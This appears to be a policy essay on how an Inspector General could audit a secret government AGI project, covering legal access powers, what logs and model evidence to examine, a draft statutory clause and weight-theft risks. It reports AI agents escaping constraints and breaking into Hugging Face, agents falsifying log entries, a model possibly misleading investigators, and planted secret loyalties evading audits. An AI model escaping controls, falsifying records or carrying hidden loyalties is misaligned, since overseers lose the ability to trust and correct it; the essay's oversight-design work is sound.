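OpenAI's systems escaped their constraints several times in 2026, beginning with a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face in July, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Suppose something similar happens in a government AGI project, and an engineer tells the IG that a model escaped its test environment twice and that managers restarted training and recorded the safety tests as passed. The IG asks for the training logs, which include the settings, code changes, alerts and test results for each version of the model.

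**Energy.** The logs are mostly about computing, so the Secretary can't lawfully withhold all of them, but he could remove entries that reveal warhead data or describe a foreign hacking attempt. Congress would learn of the removal from the IG within 37 days. The inquiry would continue with the remaining entries, which would probably show whether the tests failed. If the managers work for the contractor that runs the laboratory, the IG can't subpoena their testimony.

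The Secretary of Defense could stop the inquiry on the ground that disclosing the logs would seriously threaten national security. Congress might not get his reasons until 60 days later, and by then the project could have finished training the model. If he allows the inquiry, the IG can compel the company's engineers to testify, but the inspectors still need to be read into the project, and there is no deadline for doing that.

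The CIA Director can veto a whole inquiry or a subpoena, so he can't withhold just the logs. If he uses the veto, he must send the intelligence committees his reasons within a week. If he doesn't, employees and contractors who refuse to cooperate can lose their jobs or contracts. His lawyers could still try to withhold some log entries under another secrecy law, because the 2016 Act didn't strengthen the CIA inspector general's right of access.

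**The White House.** The engineer has no IG to tell. If the engineer is on loan from the Pentagon, the Defense IG could take the complaint and ask for any copies the Pentagon holds. The White House can keep its own copies without giving a reason, and no law requires it to report the refusal to Congress.

**A private laboratory** keeps the logs on its own servers. If the contract gives the agency a right to them, the IG can ask the agency to demand them. Otherwise the IG needs a subpoena, which the company can spend months contesting in court. If the Defense Department is the customer, the Secretary of Defense can also block the subpoena. The company may want to cooperate but worry that its employees can't legally show classified logs to inspectors who haven't been read in.

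At any of these hosts, reporting false test results could be a crime, and the IG might refer the case to the Justice Department. After a referral, an IG can still use subpoenas for civil and administrative purposes, according to a legal survey on the website of PEER, a group that represents public employees.

But the referral could reveal the inquiry to more people. In November 2026 the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence task force, which is the department's main contact with Clayton's task force. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes a memo that requires prosecutors to notify the department's task force, when it asks them to, before they open AI investigations or bring charges. That task force is partly meant to protect American leadership in AI, so officials with an interest in the project's success could learn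 that its managers were under investigation.

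## Access terms for an AGI project's watchdog

The IG of any agency that ran a secret AGI project would need to know what to ask for. An ordinary audit could confirm that the computers arrived, the contractor billed the right hours, and someone signed the safety report on time. It would reveal little about how the model behaves, who uses it, or whether anyone trained it for an undocumented purpose.

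### What an inspector would have to see

Each stage of building and deploying a model leaves different evidence. Developers run an enormous set of examples through the model and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine what it does, saving many versions along the way. Then they test the model, write the standing instructions it receives before each task, and give people accounts to use it.

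| What the inspector examines | Misuse it could reveal |
| --- | --- |
| Model weights and saved versions | An undeclared copy, or a version that someone altered after its safety tests |
| Training data and instructions | Examples or orders that teach the model to favor a person or faction |
| Computing logs | A training run that nobody declared |
| Evaluation results, including failed and repeated tests | Managers who recorded a failure as a pass |
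| Records of who used the model and for what | A few officials using it in secret, for example against political opponents |
| The running model | Behavior that contradicts the documents |

A hidden loyalty is probably the hardest of these to find. Someone who controls the training could teach a model to work normally for almost everyone but favor one official when it matters, for example by overlooking that official's allies when it screens staff for security risks. Testing the finished model may not be enough to find this. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that tests from outside mostly missed a loyalty deliberately planted in small research models, while checks of the training data did better. An AGI project's model would be far larger, so the result is only suggestive, but it is a good reason to give an IG the training data as well as the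 chance to question the model.

Officials can also misuse a model without changing it. Suppose some of them have private accounts with the safety filters off and use the model to analyze the communications of senators who oversee the project. The weights, training data and test results would look normal. Only usage records or someone who knew about the misuse could expose it. The records would have to include the account, the time, the request and any disabled safeguards, and the project's managers should not be able to edit them.

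The inspector also has to know that the model under test is the one in use. Engineers can compute a digital fingerprint from a file of weights, and changing one number in the file changes the fingerprint. If the inspector watches them do this for both copies and the fingerprints match, the weights are the same. The standing instructions may still differ, so the inspector has to compare those too. Watching a model work could also show that it differs from the one described in the safety report, as the CIA's tapes showed a technique different from the one the legal opinion described.

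### What AI companies have let outsiders see

No IG appears to have inspected the training of an advanced AI model, so the closest evidence comes from private evaluators.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let in two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI planned one two-day visit but invited the team back twice, for six days in all. The team reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning and spoke in some depth to nine researchers.

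The extra visits made a large difference because METR received a much broader set of transcripts only on the third. At first it had about 285, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. To check whether the transcripts were complete, METR drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. An IG could test a project's records similarly by picking entries from one system and looking for their counterparts in another.

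The limits of this investigation are just as useful for anyone drafting access terms:

- OpenAI set the period under review, which excluded earlier incidents in training and a later compromise of the company's own systems.
- The team could not question the model behind about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers had no access either.
- The transcripts were so long that the team relied on AI to read most of them, mainly a model that had played a small part in the attack. METR could not rule out that this model had misled it.
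- At least 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified. METR found only small-scale cases, but an inspector of an AI project can't assume that a log is accurate just because no human has touched it.
- OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the engagement.

METR also admitted that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced its judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on LessWrong saw the same weakness, and one argued that Congress should consider requiring companies to accept investigations of sufficiently severe incidents. An IG with a legal right of entry doesn't depend on being invited back, although the 2025 dismissals showed that IGs have other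 reasons to be careful.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's Sam Altman both promised independent evaluators employee-level access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team has six people, and Anthropic's staff may share almost everything with them except user data, legal information and details of the models' architecture, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre Claude a METR*.

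For an IG, the omission of user data would be the worst of these, because that data would show secret use by officials. A company has reason to withhold it to protect its customers' privacy, but that reason is much weaker in a government project, where the users are mostly officials and contractors doing government work.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations on 16 November. Depending on the assessment, they can see saved versions of models, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That covers much of what an IG would need. But in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that the scopes were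 very narrow and that nobody had access to the company's internal messages.

Apollo Research, one of the four, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI chooses which employees they may talk to, though Apollo can suggest others. UA.News reported in *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because it is unfavorable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes another condition, that Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz welcomed the program but concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge.

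Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls one of Apollo's terms "meta-transparency", the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its own work. That is better than what many IGs have. An IG's report on a secret project could at least tell Congress which questions the inspectors couldn't answer, and why.

Access also depends on whether employees feel safe talking. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but in either case, a rule requiring staff to get approval before talking to an inspector will leave some of them unsure whether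 a conversation could get them fired.

### The terms and where they come from

Eight terms would address most of the failures in the cases. Some already exist in law or in a published proposal. The rest are inferences from what went wrong, and nobody has tested them on an AI project.

| Term | Case that shows the need | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An override of other secrecy laws in clear words | OLC decided in 2015 that "all records" was not clear enough | Law since 2016 for IGs under the IG Act; extending it to the CIA's and the intelligence community's IGs is an inference |
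| Standing read-in for named staff | The White House kept the NSA's IG out for ten months, and a DHS office refused to read in its own IG | Inference, though the Pentagon already lists posts with access to all its SAPs |
| A complete register of compartments | The CIA's IG was unaware of the interrogation program for about eight months | Inference |
| Deadlines after which access is granted | The FBI held up reviews for months without formally refusing | Inference |
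| A veto held by one named official, who must give Congress reasons | DHS blocked its IG without anyone using the veto | Existing law at Defense and the CIA |
| Power to compel testimony | Ashcroft and Yoo declined to be interviewed | Published proposal, in the House's 2016 bill; the Defense IG already has it |
| Duties for contractors | The Pentagon's AI agreements may give its IG few rights to a company's records | Inference from the Energy Department's laboratory contracts |
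| Technical staff and secure test access | METR's team could not question the main model | Published proposals, including Amodei's pledge and the call for more technical expertise in the 2025 report on AI-enabled coups |

In a published request, Christopher Fox asked for authority to inspect every system, which goes further than the first term. For an AGI project, that wording would be better than a right to "records", because a company could argue that a running model isn't a record.

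The standing read-in has to cover enough people. Secretary Noem's list of thirteen included two OIG employees, and two auditors couldn't examine training data, usage logs and a running model at the same time. The read-in also shouldn't depend on the subject of an inquiry, or inspectors would have to describe their case before getting access, as DHS demanded.

A deadline for answering the IG's access requests needs a consequence if it is missed, which the Attorney General's 15-day limit for grand jury requests lacks. If unanswered requests were approved automatically at the deadline, an official who wanted to keep the IG out would have to sign a refusal.

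Contracts would have to require companies to keep saved model versions, training logs and usage records, and to answer the IG's questions about them. These requirements should also cover any commercial model the project starts from. After the Hugging Face attack, METR urged AI companies to log every incident of misbehavior systematically and to have independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A government contract could require companies to keep such a log and send it to the IG.

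Few IG offices are likely to have staff who can read a training log. They would need to hire or borrow some, and pay for computing. METR estimated that its investigation used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied. An IG should have a separate budget for this, and an AI model from outside the project to help read the logs.

### A model clause and three tests

A clause for such a project might read as follows. "The Secretary" means the head of the agency that runs it.

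> (a) Notwithstanding any other provision of law, the Inspector General may examine every record, system and model of the Project, whoever holds it, and may test any model on the Project's premises. (b) The Inspector General, and up to 15 cleared staff whom the Inspector General names, have access to every compartment of the Project from the day the compartment opens. The President may reject a named person in writing, and the Inspector General may then name another. (c) Whoever holds requested material shall preserve it at once and produce it within 10 working days. Unless the Secretary has refused by then, the request is granted, and anyone who holds the material may lawfully show it to the Inspector General. (d) Only the Secretary may refuse a request, and only in writing and to prevent serious harm to national security. The Secretary shall send the reasons to the Inspector General and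 the congressional intelligence and armed services committees within 7 days of refusing. (e) The Secretary shall keep a register of the Project's compartments, open to the Inspector General. Nobody may spend federal funds on a compartment not listed in the register.

The project's security office might refuse to brief the inspectors, as the DHS intelligence office did. Under (b), the inspectors don't need a nomination or a finding of need to know, so the office has no decision to make. It might still fail to create their computer accounts, but after ten working days (c) allows any engineer with an account to open the files for them. The inspectors would therefore wait two weeks, whereas DHS's refusal lasted almost six months before Cuffari wrote to Congress.

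The clause depends on an engineer being willing to help the inspectors. If everyone in the project is too afraid of the security office to do so, the inspectors have a right to the files but can't open them. The project could avoid this by setting up the inspectors' accounts when it creates each compartment, so that someone would have to disable an account to keep them out. The clause also doesn't cover intelligence that the project borrows from another agency's compartment, which was the kind of material at issue at DHS.

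Next, suppose the IG asks for the usage records, and the project sends thousands of pages of manuals and promises the rest soon. The Justice Department cited similar page counts in answering Horowitz's complaints. Under the clause, the IG may read the missing records on the project's own system on the eleventh working day, despite the promise. If the Secretary refuses on the tenth day, the committees receive his reasons a week later.

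Ten working days is still slow for AI. The OpenAI agents set up their main message board on 8 July, and most of the activity was over by the 13th. Paragraph (c) therefore requires the holder to preserve the material at once, including the version of the model involved. If the project had deleted the model, an IG with the logs would still be worse off than METR's team, since OpenAI said it had only locked its model away.

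The clause is weakest against an unlisted compartment. Suppose four officials have had a private copy of the model trained to favor them and left it off the register. The IG can't request a file from a compartment nobody has mentioned. Paragraph (e) makes spending on the compartment illegal, but that may deter an accountant more than it deters the officials. Paragraph (c) protects people only when they show the IG material that the IG has requested, so it doesn't cover an engineer who volunteers the secret.

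One more sentence would fill that gap: "Anyone may tell the Inspector General about a compartment missing from the register, regardless of classification or any secrecy agreement." The idea comes from the law on unidentified anomalous phenomena, which already allows such reports to a Pentagon office.

An IG can also test the register by checking how much computing the project uses, because the copy has to run on chips that somebody can count. Other secret programs rarely allow a check like this. If the project has 100,000 chips, they provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the registered compartments, maintenance and idle time account for 69 million, the remaining 3 million need an explanation, since they equal the output of more than 4,000 chips running all month. The check is good at detecting a large hidden training run, but it could miss a small adjustment to an existing model,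 which might use too few chip-hours to distinguish from ordinary accounting errors. The officials could also avoid the check by using computers somewhere else.

The clause leaves out testimony and the details of contracts, which need separate provisions.

### Theft of the weights

Anyone who copies the weights of an AGI model has the model, and the government couldn't get it back. A foreign state with a copy would save years of work. The IG's office would be an attractive target because its staff could enter every compartment. A security officer who wanted to keep those staff away from the weights would have a serious reason, even if the officer had nothing to hide.

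Most inspection doesn't require a copy, however. The IG's staff could question the model, read the logs and supervise the fingerprint check inside the project's building. METR and Redwood tried a version of this between 21 July and 11 August 2026, when each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, which "never left the premises", and found several new vulnerabilities. So evaluators can do useful work under tight security, though the review doesn't establish that the same precautions would stop a trained spy.

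Precautions can also damage an inspection. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that AI companies have discussed having their own employees watch embedded evaluators at work. An escort from the project would see what the inspectors were looking for and could warn the people concerned. The escort should therefore come from a security office outside the project and must not discuss the inquiry with the project's managers.

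Some tests require more than talking to the model. To study its internal workings, inspectors may have to run their own software with access to its weights, and that software could leak information. Security staff could reasonably check the software first and search everything that leaves the room. Refusing a particular test because there is no safe way to run it is a proper use of the Secretary's veto, and the reasons should be easy to put in writing.

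### More insiders, presidential control and delay

Fifteen inspectors would add only 1 percent to a project with 1,500 cleared workers, but this figure understates the security risk because an engineer may know one compartment while the inspectors can enter all of them. Investigators can also be spies, as Robert Hanssen was at the FBI. The project can reduce the risk by requiring inspectors to work in pairs near the weights and by recording what each of them opens, with the records going to the IG and the outside security office. Inspectors may also improve security, as the NSA's OIG did when it found that Stellar Wind was vulnerable to exposure. The added risk seems worth taking for a small, fixed group of inspectors, but it would be harder to defend for an open-ended one.

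A President could object, citing *Egan*, that the clause takes away his control over who sees secrets. Paragraph (b) partly meets this objection because it lets him reject any individual he distrusts. He could still reject every name in turn, as long as he did it in writing. He might also claim a constitutional power to ignore (b), and OLC might agree. No court is likely to hear the case, so the clause couldn't stop a determined President, but it could keep a security officer or program manager from using the President's power without asking him, which is closer to what happened at DHS.

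The objection about delay is stronger for AI than for most programs, because the usual reason for a secret AGI project would be to stay ahead of a rival. Inspectors take up the time of the engineers who understand the system best, and their tests use computing power that the project wants for training. METR's team needed nine researchers during what it called an unusually busy period. Some delay is unavoidable, but the clause gives the IG no power to stop a training run, and inspectors with their own accounts would have less need to interrupt engineers. The FBI's page-by-page screening also suggests that keeping inspectors out can take more work than letting them in.

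Granting access by default has its own risk, because a Secretary's staff might miss a deadline and let the IG see something the Secretary would have withheld. At most 16 cleared people would then have read it, inside a guarded building. If Congress added a sentence allowing late refusals, the Secretary could still stop them from seeing more.
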